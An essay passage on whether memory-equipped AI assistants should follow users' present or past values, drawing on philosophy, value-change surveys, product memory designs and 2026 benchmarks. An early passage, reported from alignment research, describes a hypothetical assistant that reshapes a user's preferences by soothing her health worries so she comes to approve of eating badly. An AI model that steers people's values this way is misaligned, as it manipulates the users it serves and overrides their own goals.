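# Should AI assistants follow their users' values as those values change over the years?

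## How people's values change, and what an assistant could do about it

An AI assistant with a memory can serve the same person for years, drawing on stored facts, summaries and past conversations. Meanwhile, the person keeps learning, ageing and changing their mind. Sooner or later the assistant's record of what they care about no longer matches what they ask for, and its developers need a rule for what it should do then. The question belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and it draws on older philosophical debates about personal identity and self-control.

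Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the problem with the example of Alice, who has poor health. She asks her assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. The assistant can follow her earlier request and refuse, or follow her present one and place the order. Most training methods don't address this choice because they represent what a person wants with a single, fixed reward function, which is a rule that scores outcomes.

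Now suppose developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned in training that soothing her worries about her health pleased her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It soothes her, she settles into eating badly, and in the end she is truly satisfied and approves of what the assistant did. The Alice of the beginning might have found the same outcome horrifying. This time the change in her is induced, meaning that it would not have happened without the system. Carroll and colleagues compare the conflict between earlier and later selves to a conflict between different people, but they see an extra difficulty in it, because the assistant may get to decide what the later self will want, which someone arbitrating between two neighbours usually cannot do.

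### Preferences, values and commitments

The word "want" covers several different things in Alice's case. One is a preference, which ranks one option over another and may be passing or lasting. For example, on a Friday evening Alice prefers a burger to a salad. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call preference a thin concept in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Alice's preference can mean that she is disposed to choose the burger, that she likes it more, or that she judges it better all things considered, but none of these meanings includes her reasons.

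A value is something a person treats as important across many situations and uses to judge their own preferences. Alice values health if it affects how she sleeps and works as well as what she eats, and if she can notice her craving for a burger and wish she did not have it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people construct their preferences from their values by evaluating the options against several standards (health, pleasure, cost), weighing those standards against each other as far as they can, and then deciding. The same values can therefore lead Alice to order a salad one evening and a burger the next, so a log of her orders would be a poor guide to what she values.

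A commitment is a decision a person makes now to settle what they will do later, even if their wishes change. Alice's first instruction is one. It resembles what the philosopher Michael Bratman called a partial plan, since it fixes one part of the future and leaves the rest open. She presumably gave the instruction because she expected to want fast food again, so it was not a prediction that she wouldn't.

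When she asks for the burger after all, her values may or may not have changed. She may still value health and be giving in to a craving, in which case the request is a lapse. She may have decided, after months of thought, that the extra years are not worth the diet. Or her doctor may have given her the all-clear, so the reason for her commitment is gone although her values are the same. She could type the same words in each case, so an assistant that goes by the request alone can't tell which case it is.

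### Ways in which values change

Some changes in values come from learning, as when Alice finds out that a food she avoided is harmless, or tries running and discovers that she enjoys it. Others come from reflection on what she already believes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add adaptation, in which people come to want what their circumstances allow; drift, which happens for no particular reason; deliberate choice, as when someone practises an art to appreciate it better; and transformation, of the kind that philosophers associate with becoming a parent.

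When Alice's values change through learning or reflection, the assistant can try to serve the preferences she would have if she knew more or had thought harder, and treat her actual requests as evidence of those preferences. This approach does not help with drift, choice or transformation. A person who has drifted from one set of values to another is no better informed than before, so the assistant cannot favor either set on that ground. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this the challenge of genuine value change. Part of the difficulty is deciding which changes are legitimate, meaning that they came about by a process the person has no good reason to object to.

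Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, sorts changes by what happens to the old value. In replacement, a new value displaces an earlier one on the same issue. Anna ate meat, came to think that animals matter morally, and is now a vegetarian. In development, a new value joins the existing ones. Bob still values courage but now values compassion too. In refinement, the value stays and its content grows. Clara once took honesty to mean not saying false things, and she now thinks it also rules out misleading people with true statements. An assistant with a long memory would have a different problem in each case. Its note on Anna would be out of date, and its note on Bob would be incomplete. The error in its note on Clara would be the hardest to catch, because the word "honesty" would still be correct.

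Ammann considers a change in values genuine only if it makes a real difference to how the person reasons and acts, and if the person could have gone another way. By this standard, someone who obeys at gunpoint has not changed values, and neither has someone whose fixed, hidden value simply develops in the only way it could.

One objection to this picture is that only instrumental values ever change. I might want a yellow box because I believe it contains chocolates, and lose interest when I learn that it is empty, but I still like chocolate as much as before. Perhaps all apparent value change is like that. Garry, who taught himself to love poetry, may have always valued pleasure and found a new source of it. If this were right, the assistant would have a much easier task. It would find the user's fixed, fundamental values and treat any apparent change as new information about how to serve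 them.

Ammann replies that one can always posit a deeper value to explain a change, so the theory cannot predict which changes will happen. Knowing that Garry seeks pleasure, for example, does not help predict whether he will come to like jazz. She also argues that people have limited minds and keep meeting situations on which they have never formed a view, so it is hard to believe that they held every later value in latent form from the start. Her reply works against the objection as a general theory, but it does not answer the objection in many individual cases, such as Alice's all-clear from the doctor, which is the same kind of case as the yellow box. Still, the deeper values that the objection relies on are too abstract to guide an assistant, since both Alices want a good life and that does not settle whether to order the burger.

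### How far adults' values move

Most long-term research on values uses the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who distinguished ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranged them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. People's values seem to change in line with this arrangement. *The Structure of Value Change* reports four longitudinal studies in which compatible values rose or fell together in the same person, while conflicting ones moved in opposite directions.

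*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch adults through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. For each value, it correlated people's rank in the sample at the start with their rank at the end. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept their rank, and 0 that the earlier ranking did not predict the later one. The average was 0.44. But the correlation between 2008 and 2009 was only 0.53, and few people change their values that much in a year, so much of the shortfall is probably noise from a short questionnaire that measured two of the values with a single item each. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues) used Schwartz's own Portrait Values Questionnaire with 270 people in their twenties and found average correlations of 0.69 and then 0.77 over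 successive four-year gaps. The review *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, which covers 25 adult samples, also reports moderate to high stability.

Some people's values change much more than others'. Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of their own values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The mean correlation was 0.61, but a quarter of the sample fell below 0.47, and the youngest generation, born from 1980 on, averaged 0.48. In that generation, stimulation and power became less important, while security, benevolence, universalism and self-direction became more important. The figures may understate change somewhat, since the analysis included only people who answered all seven surveys, about a quarter of the original panel.

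*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) tracked 242 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers in Germany over 18 years, from an average age of 28 to 46. The importance they gave to conservation values (order, politeness, tradition) rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a scale from 0 to 8, and other values shifted less. A little over 40 per cent of the variation in answers was within individuals rather than between them, but steady trends over time explained only about 3 to 5 per cent, so much of the within-person variation could be temporary fluctuation or measurement error. In a second panel, drawn from the general population and covering up to 26 years, Smallenbroek and colleagues again found that values keep changing in adulthood, though more slowly than in youth.

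Over ten years, an assistant should therefore expect most adult users' values to shift slowly and some users, especially young ones, to reorder theirs substantially. These panels ended in 2020 or earlier, before chatbots came into wide use, so they give a rough idea of how values develop without one. But they measure very broad values, so Alice could change her whole attitude to food without much change in her scores for "hedonism" or "security".

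People may also be bad at foreseeing such changes, which matters for anyone who, like Alice, gives instructions on behalf of a later self. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked some people how much they had changed over the past ten years and others how much they would change over the next ten. They then compared the predictions of people of a given age with the recollections of people ten years older. In their study of Schwartz's ten values, with 2,717 adults, the younger group expected less change than the older group remembered. The gap narrowed with age but persisted among people over 50. Another of their studies, with 7,130 adults, found the same for favourite music, food, holidays, hobbies and best friends. In a small final study, people said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years, while others said they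 would pay $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago next week.

*The "end of history illusion" illusion* (Jarrett, 2013) pointed out within days that the study had not measured how much these people really changed, so the older group may have remembered more change than there was. Also, for someone who expects to change but doesn't know in which direction, the best prediction on each scale is no change. The concert prices are hard to compare too, because fans of a former favourite have had ten years to hear its worse albums. Quoidbach and colleagues had checked recollections of personality against a separate panel of 3,808 Americans and found them about right, but they had no such check for values.

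In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) surveyed 155 students twice, a year apart, and 203 graduating students twice, four months apart, to compare the change each person predicted, underwent and remembered. Participants underestimated the size of their future change by 0.72 standard deviations and of their past change by 0.51, averaged over personality, values and a knowledge test. They predicted improvement but largely failed to predict decline. Some of this underestimation may be noise, because two ratings taken months apart differ a little even in a person who has not changed, while a prediction made minutes after the current rating avoids that error. The only measure that did not fit the pattern was a ten-item personality scale, which was also more reliable than the five-item scale used alongside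 it.

Other results depend on the trait and on how change is counted. Busseri and Harris (2020) defended their earlier finding that most American adults either predicted their future life satisfaction accurately or expected too much change in it. They attributed the disagreement to whether researchers count the direction of change or only its size. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, found that Americans rate personality as changing less over a lifetime than nearly everything else about a person, although panels with 166,971 participants show it changing about as much or more. The illusion is likely for values too, but its size is uncertain.

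### Two readings of "what the user wants"

The rule that an assistant should do what the user wants is ambiguous when the user's wants change. Suppose a manager says in March, "Send the figures to the head of sales," and the head of sales leaves in April. The manager may have meant that particular person, or whoever holds the post when the figures are ready. Similarly, "what Alice wants" can mean what she wanted when she spoke, which was no fast food, or whatever she wants each time the assistant acts. Philosophers call the first reading *de re* and the second *de dicto*.

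On the fixed reading, the assistant refuses to order the burger, even after the doctor's all-clear. It places the order on the updating reading, but Alice first asked it to stop updating where food was concerned, and an assistant that always updates cannot do that. The updating reading also lets an assistant succeed by changing what Alice wants to match what she gets, as it did in the second half of her story.

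There are five main answers to what the assistant should do instead. It could follow Alice's present values and order the food, because she is the one living her life now. It could hold her to her earlier commitment and refuse, because she gave the instruction with an evening like this in mind. It could weigh her past, present and future selves against each other, so that the earlier request counts but doesn't settle the matter alone. If its own soothing caused the change, it could go by what she would have wanted without its influence. Or it could question the change with her and ask whether she still accepts her old reasons before it acts on either request.

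## What today's assistants do when a user changes

Assistants in use in 2026 already act on one of these answers, mostly as a by-product of how their memory works. When Alice asks for the burger, her assistant can take her earlier request into account only if some trace of it is still in memory and reaches the model. The rules for writing, revising and deleting memories therefore largely determine whether the assistant acts on her earlier wishes or her current ones.

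### How assistant memory works

The language model behind a chatbot keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. The chatbot's memory is text stored separately, and software copies parts of it into the model's input when the user starts a new conversation or sends a message.

In many systems, a language model reads the conversation and writes down what seems worth keeping, such as "Alice is trying to eat healthily". Other systems keep the raw messages. The software then stores this text either as lines in one running document or as separate entries. Each separate entry usually gets an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. When Alice writes again, a system with a running document can show the model all of it, while a system with separate entries retrieves only the few whose embeddings are closest to her new message.

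Systems also differ in how they handle new information that conflicts with old. A system that stores separate entries may keep both the old entry and the new one, and a later search can return either or both. In a system that keeps a running document, a language model rewrites the text. In *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), models kept such a document by adding, editing, removing and merging lines, and each update dropped or reworded about 14 per cent of the lines. About 83 per cent of the ideas survived in some form when the document had room for 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), and about 91 per cent survived with twice the room, but the exact wording often disappeared. Rewording does little harm to a note that Alice likes Thai food, but it could easily reduce "refuse to order fast food, even if I ask" to "prefers healthy food" and lose the commitment.

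*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole cycle as two operations. Before each task *i*, the system updates its memory M by computing M*ᵢ* = UPDATE(M*ᵢ*₋₁, H*ᵢ*), where H*ᵢ* is what has happened since the last task. During the task, the model uses RETRIEVE(M*ᵢ*, q*ᵢ*), the part of the memory relevant to the request q*ᵢ*. Because the new memory depends only on the old memory and recent events, if one update drops Alice's request, later updates can't restore it unless she mentions it again.

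### ChatGPT's two memories

ChatGPT has had two kinds of memory. The first, saved memories, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024, is a list of separate notes. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, its announcement of the current system, ChatGPT wrote these notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reviews past chats and works out what is worth knowing about the user without needing such a request.

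OpenAI explains on its help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* that saved memories stay until the user deletes them, whereas details from past chats can change as ChatGPT updates what is helpful to remember. It recommends saved memories for anything a user always wants ChatGPT to keep in mind, so Alice's instruction would belong there. In that sense, saving it favours her earlier self. But a saved memory falls far short of precommitment, because she can tell ChatGPT to forget it at any time, including on the Friday evening when she wants the burger.

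On 4 June 2026, OpenAI began to roll out a much more capable version of dreaming, a ChatGPT feature that updates a summary of the user in the background. The user can read and correct this summary. One of OpenAI's reasons was that saved memories went stale, so ChatGPT might still recommend restaurants in Singapore after the user had flown home. Another was that memories could contradict one another. Thurrott, a technology news site, quotes a company statement in which one of two conflicting notes is that the user is training for a marathon. Such a conflict may be a mistake, but it may also arise because the user changed, with each note true when ChatGPT wrote it. Keeping only the newer note makes the memory more accurate about the present but removes the evidence that the user once wanted something else.

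OpenAI tests whether its memory systems carry useful facts forward, follow preferences and constraints, and stay current as time passes. In the company's internal tests, reported by Aesop Academy (2026), recall of facts rose from 67.9 per cent in the 2025 system to 82.8 per cent in the new one. Adherence to stored preferences rose from 55.3 to 71.3 per cent, so the new system still failed to follow them in more than a quarter of the tests. To test whether memory stays current, OpenAI uses questions whose right answer depends on how much time has passed, and it reports a substantial improvement on these.

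The second and third aims, following preferences and staying current, can conflict. OpenAI's example of following a preference is a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas and should get vegetarian ones. Its examples of staying current are a birthday that passes and a trip that ends, after which "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". These are changes in circumstances, which users would want the assistant to take into account. A harder case is a vegetarian who starts asking for chicken recipes. Following the stored preference and staying current would then require different answers, and none of OpenAI's published examples covers this case.

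Some users can still switch between the continually updated summary and the older list, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. With this setting, Alice could choose between a memory that updates by default as she changes and one that keeps her earlier request until she removes it. OpenAI, however, presents the choice as one between an improved feature and a legacy one.

### Claude and Gemini

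Anthropic changed how its assistant Claude's memory works on 25 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). Claude previously summarised a user's chats and refreshed the summary every 24 hours. It now saves individual topics during the conversation, and users can read, edit or delete each one, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a project deadline that moves to September, and Claude takes the new date into account in the next conversation. A topic file is more durable than a summary rebuilt every day, but Claude also revises it as the user's circumstances change, so in practice this design too mostly follows the user's current situation.

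By default, Claude does not save information about sensitive subjects, including health, religious beliefs, politics and gender identity. Users can turn this on, and Anthropic suggests doing so for something like a gluten allergy that matters for recipes. The default protects privacy, but it also keeps several of the areas in which people's values matter most to them out of Claude's memory. If a user lost their faith over five years, Claude would have no outdated note to correct. Alice's request might not be saved either, because it concerns her health. Anthropic says that if she turned the setting on and later turned it off, Claude would delete the sensitive notes it had saved.

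Google's Gemini also combines notes that users write with information from past chats. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains that users can type in what they want Gemini to remember, or ask it to remember something during a conversation. According to Google's announcement of the feature, a separate setting, on by default, lets Gemini draw on key details and preferences from earlier chats, which users manage by deleting those chats. Alice could therefore give Gemini a standing instruction in March and then talk often about burgers in later chats. Gemini would have access to both and would have to work out which one mattered, since Google describes it as deciding for itself which parts of this context are relevant to a request.

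### What is left of an earlier value

Of the five answers, only following Alice's present values requires no history. To hold her to her commitment, an assistant needs her original instruction, preferably in her own words. To weigh her selves against each other, it needs to know what each of them wanted and for how long. To discount changes it caused, it needs some record of what it said to her before she changed. Knowing her old reasons helps if it wants to question the change with her.

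Current products keep parts of this history, but mostly outside the memory that the model reads by default. ChatGPT keeps the original chats until the user deletes them. Under some personalised answers, it also lists source chats and files that the user can open, although the list may leave out some of what shaped the answer. Saved memories have a version history on some plans and platforms. On paid plans, Claude can search past chats and link to the originals. But if Alice deletes a chat, Claude keeps the notes it took from it, so it can have a note of one of her values without a record of where it came from.

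Memory sometimes keeps dates, as in the Singapore example. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes a place in memory for recording why a user changed or whether the assistant contributed. In principle the chats contain both, since they include the assistant's messages too. Someone who read Alice's conversations might notice that she stopped asking about vegetables after weeks of reassurance from the assistant. A summary that says "Alice enjoys fast food and isn't worried about her diet" would be accurate, but it would give the model no reason to check those conversations.

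### Tests of whether assistants keep up

In 2026, researchers published several tests of how assistants cope with changing preferences. In one of them, *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), the user never announces the change. For example, one simulated user likes Socratic discussion but comes to prefer direct advice after she becomes a chief executive, and she mentions only the new job. For each question, the model reads six months of a user's conversations, which average about 4,300 turns, and has to pick the reply that suits the user now from five options. The 4,245 questions, drawn from 360 simulated users, cover both changed and unchanged preferences. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong options suits the old preference.

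The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 per cent of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. This is possible because Li and colleagues kept only questions that a panel of five models got wrong without the history. When models answered wrongly, they chose the outdated option 29.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 25 per cent if errors were spread evenly. They were also 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Both differences are consistent across models but small, so most of the difficulty is in working out what the user likes at all.

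A follow-up with two newer models is better evidence that assistants have a specific problem with change. On 200 questions about changed preferences, GPT-6 Astra scored 27 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon 58 per cent when they saw only the relevant conversations, which was no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. The models had often failed to infer the change from the conversations they were given, so better search would not have helped much. A standard keyword search also found the conversation about the life event for just 18.5 per cent of questions, slightly less often than random selection would have, since users rarely mention how they like to discuss philosophy when they talk about a new job.

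It is less clear that an assistant should draw such conclusions on its own. To make the simulated changes realistic, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks and asked them to rate six preferences before and after an event they had planned. Of 470 events, 17.5 per cent changed people's preferences, meaning that two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. By this measure, an assistant that assumed a large shift after every event would be wrong more than four times out of five. People also disagree about what an event implies. Given the old preference and the user's messages about the event, at least two of three annotators picked the intended new preference for 87 per cent of 60 questions, but all three did so for only 70 per cent. Asking the user would supply the missing sentence that helped the models so much.

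PersonaMem-v3, by Jiang and colleagues, is closer to what people do online. It starts from more than a million social media interactions in 200 user histories. These histories come from a Meta dataset and were made by pooling and resampling real people's records. A language model then expanded them into simulated activity across feeds, chatbots and calendars. One test checks whether an assistant still relies on a short-term interest after it has expired. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the assistant gave outdated answers in 25.7 per cent of cases when it used a running document of notes, and in 51.4 per cent when it used Mem0, a commercial system that retrieves separate entries. An entry about an old interest is still close in meaning to related questions after the user has moved on, so the search keeps finding it.

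Jiang and colleagues list car shipping, cruise planning and Spanish practice among the expired interests that assistants wrongly brought up. The first two end when the car arrives and the cruise is over. The test treats Spanish as expired too, but someone who stops practising may have lost interest or may have lapsed and be glad of a reminder, and the record of their behaviour could look the same either way. Most interests in the data did not fade, though the window was only 30 days. Of 1,554 sustained patterns of interest, 77 per cent kept recurring, 13 per cent declined and 8 per cent grew.

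VitaBench 2.0 tests assistants on ordering deliveries, booking travel and arranging visits to shops and restaurants for 56 simulated users, who have over 2,000 preferences between them. Some preferences appear, disappear or change between tasks, and the assistant has to infer this from conversations and records of the user's behaviour. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 50.3 per cent of tasks when it could read the whole history, 45.4 per cent when it kept its own notes and 43.0 per cent when it retrieved stored records. Forgetting explains only part of the failures, since even when Chen and colleagues gave models the user's true preferences, the best model families completed only a little over half of the tasks.

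VitaBench also includes tasks in which the assistant lacks a necessary fact and should ask the user or look it up. Claude models averaged 27.4 on these, compared with 46.0 on the ordinary tasks, and the DeepSeek and GLM models showed similar gaps. The missing facts concern the user's circumstances, not their values, but the result casts doubt on any rule that relies on the assistant to notice when to check with the user.

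Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, test how assistants handle users' preferences about the assistant itself, such as how much it explains and whether it asks before acting. Their benchmark, MemPABench, follows four simulated users, with personalities based on sitcom characters, through 99 sessions over four months. Each user changes five preferences, and an assistant gets credit for a preference only if it chooses correctly both before and after the change. Assistants that kept notes in a file did so 25.4 per cent of the time, compared with 11.2 per cent for assistants without memory and 10.8 to 15.0 per cent for three systems based on retrieval. Random guessing was right on 45.2 per cent of single choices, so it would be right both times about a fifth of the time, and even the best memory system did only slightly better than that. When the researchers told the assistants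 the right preference, the assistants chose correctly both times in 98.3 per cent of cases.

In one of these cases, a user had objected to a reminder that the assistant sent unprompted. All four memory systems stored the objection, but only file memory gave it to the model when the next such decision came up. However, file memory often applied work preferences to the user's personal life, or the reverse. An assistant that confuses the two settings could also mistake a difference between them for a change over time, and overwrite a preference that the user still holds at work.

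### What the tests count as correct

All four benchmarks treat the user's latest preference as the right one to serve. HorizonBench makes this explicit by defining the reward for a reply *r* to a message *x* as R(x, r; u*ₜ*), where u*ₜ* is the user's state at time *t*. The history matters only as evidence of that state. This is the updating reading of "what the user wants". It gives no weight to an earlier self, so a commitment counts only while the user still agrees with it. If Alice had come to prefer the burger and asked for it in such a test, an assistant that refused would lose the point.

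That is a reasonable way to score most of the preferences in these tests. Users don't need protection from a new taste in hotels, and an assistant can't apply any of the five answers well unless it can tell that a user has changed. But the tests don't assess whether a change should be followed, and they don't separate changes that the assistant caused from others. MemPABench comes closest, since in each of its change events the user revises a preference because of something the assistant did. For example, a user might start to insist on confirming messages after the assistant sends one too early. That user has learned something about the assistant, so following the change seems right. But the same scoring would also reward an assistant for adapting to a user it had talked out of their goals. A developer who used these scores as the only target would get better at making an assistant follow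 users' current preferences, but would not learn how it handles changes that it caused or that it perhaps shouldn't follow.

The benchmarks also deal mainly with preferences, which are easier to observe than values. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) studied values directly by having 20 people text a chatbot for a month, sending an average of about 159 messages each. A language model then used the chats to predict their answers to a 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. The predictions matched the participants' own answers moderately well, but overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. Participants objected when the model inferred too much from the topics they happened to discuss, or relied on stereotypes. Even so, 13 of the 20 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values.

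A month of chats from 20 people can't show whether a model would notice a change in values, since Yun and colleagues compared its predictions with a single set of answers. But over a longer period, the bias could cause an assistant that underestimates how much its user values tradition to miss a shift like the peace activists' slow turn towards conservation values for years. The user might well trust its account of their values anyway.

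## The case for following the user's present values

The simplest of the five answers is that the assistant should follow Alice's present values. The 2026 memory tests are based on this answer but include no argument for it. The arguments come mostly from moral philosophy.

### The premises

One premise is that the present user bears the consequences of the assistant's choice. If the assistant refuses, Alice goes without the dinner she wants tonight, while nothing that happens tonight can please or disappoint her past self. That is a good reason to set aside her past values, but not to favour her present values over her future ones, because at sixty she will also live with the effects of the food. The best defence is that most people care about their own future, so an assistant that follows Alice's present values will usually take her later health into account.

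The present Alice also tends to know more. When she gave her instruction, she could only guess what the diet would be like, and she has since lived on it for months. If people underestimate how much they will change, the instructions they write for a later self often rest on a poor forecast of that self. But the premise that the present self knows more doesn't cover drift, and someone who is very hungry may know all the same facts but pay attention to fewer of them.

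For those cases the argument needs the premise that Alice has the right to run her own life, including the right to make choices that are no wiser than her earlier ones. A neighbour who knows more about nutrition doesn't get to choose her dinner. If an earlier Alice did have authority over later ones, that authority would have no obvious limit. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, raises this problem for resolute choice, a theory on which people should pick the plan that best serves their preferences at the time and then follow it strictly. A person would choose a plan for their whole life as soon as one was available, and from then on it would be irrational to act on any new preference. Pettigrew doubts that "the dead hand of the past" should have so much control.

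The last premise is that a wish Alice has given up does not give her a reason to act merely because she once had it. If it gives her no reason, it presumably gives none to an assistant acting for her. On these premises, an assistant that refuses to update serves Alice as she used to be, and she no longer agrees with it. Some philosophers would add that the earlier Alice no longer exists, but the argument does not depend on that.

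### Parfit on abandoned desires

The best-known discussion of the last premise is in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which argues against the theory that each of us has most reason to do what best fulfils all our own desires over our whole lives. Defenders of this theory usually say that the timing of a desire makes no difference, so next year's desires count as much as today's. Parfit asked what follows if last year's desires count as well.

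Many past desires stop counting as soon as the person loses them, because they were conditional on their own persistence. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if they still feel like swimming by then. Parfit thinks many of the desires we expect to enjoy fulfilling are like this, since we wouldn't enjoy fulfilling them after the desire had gone. Most of the preferences in an assistant's memory, such as a taste in hotels, are also conditional in this way, so the assistant can drop them as soon as the user does. Alice's instruction is different, because she told the assistant to refuse even if she later asked.

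Parfit's own example of an unconditional desire is his wish to be a poet, which was what he most wanted from the age of 7 to 24. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later wanted something else. The desire then faded, although he never decided that poetry mattered less. If the timing of a desire makes no difference, he still has a strong reason to write poems, and he expects most of us to find that hard to believe.

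In another example, a man spends fifty years paying into a fund to save Venice, then develops a new passion and stops caring about the city. He has only a few years to live. If the strength and duration of desires both count, his old desires may outweigh everything he wants now or will want later, in which case it would be irrational for him to stop paying.

These cases force Parfit's opponent either to accept that people have strong reasons to serve desires they no longer feel, or to concede that timing matters, which makes it harder to explain why future desires should count equally with present ones. Parfit relies on readers finding the first option incredible and doesn't prove that abandoned desires give no reasons. Luper expresses doubts about his case in *Past Desires and the Dead*. Conceding that timing matters would also create a problem for a defender of present values. An assistant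 that ignored Alice's past desires only because they are not present would have the same reason to ignore her future ones, so the weight it gave her later health would depend entirely on how much she cares about it now.

Parfit has a more direct argument about desires that rest on a value judgement or ideal. Someone who loses such a desire by changing their mind can reasonably ignore it, because it depended on a judgement they now reject. He makes an exception for changes that people regard as a corruption. He remarks that many poets choose worse and worse poems for successive editions of their selected works. A poet who foresaw this should give more weight to the earlier choices, but only because the poet *still* believes they were better.

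One objection is that it is arrogant to assume one's latest view is the best one. Parfit answers that this doubt, if it is sound, applies to other people's views as well as to one's own past views. If Alice should defer to her earlier self because that self was as likely to be right, she should also defer to every well-informed stranger who is as likely to be right. Yet nobody thinks her assistant should consult those strangers before carrying out an everyday request.

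### Replies from Dorsey and Bykvist

Dorsey (2018), in *Prudence and past selves*, argues that people can benefit their past selves and that prudence sometimes requires them to. Someone who starts a long-term project, such as knitting a sweater, needs their later self to finish it, and so expects that self to recognise the effort already made. But everyone also has past selves who started projects and needed them to finish. Dorsey thinks that someone who expects their future self to cooperate but won't cooperate with their past self is like someone who asks for a favour they would not return.

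Kauppinen, in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, thinks Dorsey can't treat past and present selves as both separate and the same person. If they are separate, the knitter doesn't owe it to herself to finish a sweater that another self began. If they are one person, there is no debt between selves to explain, and she has the same reason to care about her past efforts as about her present ones. Kauppinen accepts that what someone does now can make earlier effort worthwhile, as when a recovered alcoholic uses what he learned to help young addicts. But a past preference alone gives no reason to act. If an 11-year-old wants to spend his fiftieth birthday on a rollercoaster but dreads the ride by the time he turns fifty, his earlier wish gives him no reason to get on. When two projects are equally worthwhile, Kauppinen gives the present one priority by default, because people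 couldn't carry out plans over time if their current aims did not rule out competing ones.

Much therefore depends on what Alice did after giving her instruction. If she spent two years bringing her blood pressure down, she could now waste that project, and both Dorsey and Kauppinen can explain why that should bother her. She has little to waste if she only typed the instruction and never changed how she ate.

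The philosopher Krister Bykvist gives past preferences a smaller role. In *Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist, 2006), he considers a person who will prefer being unmarried if they marry, and being married if they don't. He argues that what counts is how someone feels about a life while leading it. *Diachronic or Counterfactual?* (Moreno, 2025) discusses Bykvist's later work, which applies a similar idea to periods within a life. Suppose someone lives adventurously when young and quietly when old. Her young self rates the adventurous years +10 and the quiet years −5, while her old self rates them −3 and +7. On Bykvist's account, her well-being is 10 in youth and 7 in old age, because only her attitude to each period at the time counts. He allows that her attitudes to the other period may matter when we judge her life as a whole.

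Moreno objects that this leaves out attitudes that may be real. A young man who loves grapes probably doesn't care whether he will have them at eighty, so ignoring his view of that future loses nothing. But if he did care, Moreno sees no good reason to exclude that attitude. Counting each self's attitudes to both periods would give the woman 5 in youth and 4 in old age. Alice's instruction was about what she would eat later, so Moreno's objection applies to her case. But on Moreno's way of counting, the burger makes things go worse for the Alice who gave the instruction, not for the Alice who eats it. It seems odd for an assistant to refuse someone dinner to improve her past.

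In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen finds that each position a preference utilitarian might reasonably take on past preferences creates new problems, so the philosophical dispute is unlikely to end soon. An assistant may not need to wait for it to end, because Dorsey and Kauppinen are discussing what a person has reason to do. If Alice has a reason to honour her old project, she is the one entitled to weigh it, as she is with her reasons to phone her mother. Someone who wants the assistant to refuse must also show that the earlier Alice had authority over the later one.

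### Changes of mind in law

The law gives people wide freedom to change their minds about their own lives. In common-law countries, people with mental capacity can revoke a will at any time, even if they wrote in it that it was irrevocable. Patients with capacity can withdraw consent to treatment, and volunteers can leave a medical trial without giving a reason. Under the European Union's data protection regulation, people can withdraw consent to the use of their data at any time, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Since 2022, either spouse in England and Wales has been able to end a marriage by stating that it has broken down, without proving fault.

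When courts hold people to earlier choices, someone else has usually relied on those choices. A borrower can't cancel a mortgage because she no longer likes the house, and a donor can't normally take back a completed gift. Even then, the usual remedy for a broken contract is money. A singer who walks out may have to pay damages, and a court may stop her from singing for a rival, but it will not order her to sing. Alice's instruction is more like a will than a contract, because nobody else gave anything up in return for it.

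In some exceptions, people bind only themselves. British gamblers can register with Gamstop, a national scheme that blocks them from licensed gambling sites, and they can't cancel until the minimum period they chose ends. The scheme is the closest legal parallel to what Alice asked for. But it covers one activity for a fixed time, and people join it knowing that they can't leave early. An assistant that treated every old instruction as binding would go far beyond that.

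The law also tends to require more than a passing wish. Revoking a will takes a formal act, such as signing a new one or destroying the old one, and an applicant for divorce in England must wait 20 weeks before asking for the first of two court orders. These rules leave the decision to the person as she is now but make her less likely to act on a temporary mood.

### If the present wish is a lapse

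If tonight's request is a lapse, an assistant that orders the burger seems to help Alice act against herself.

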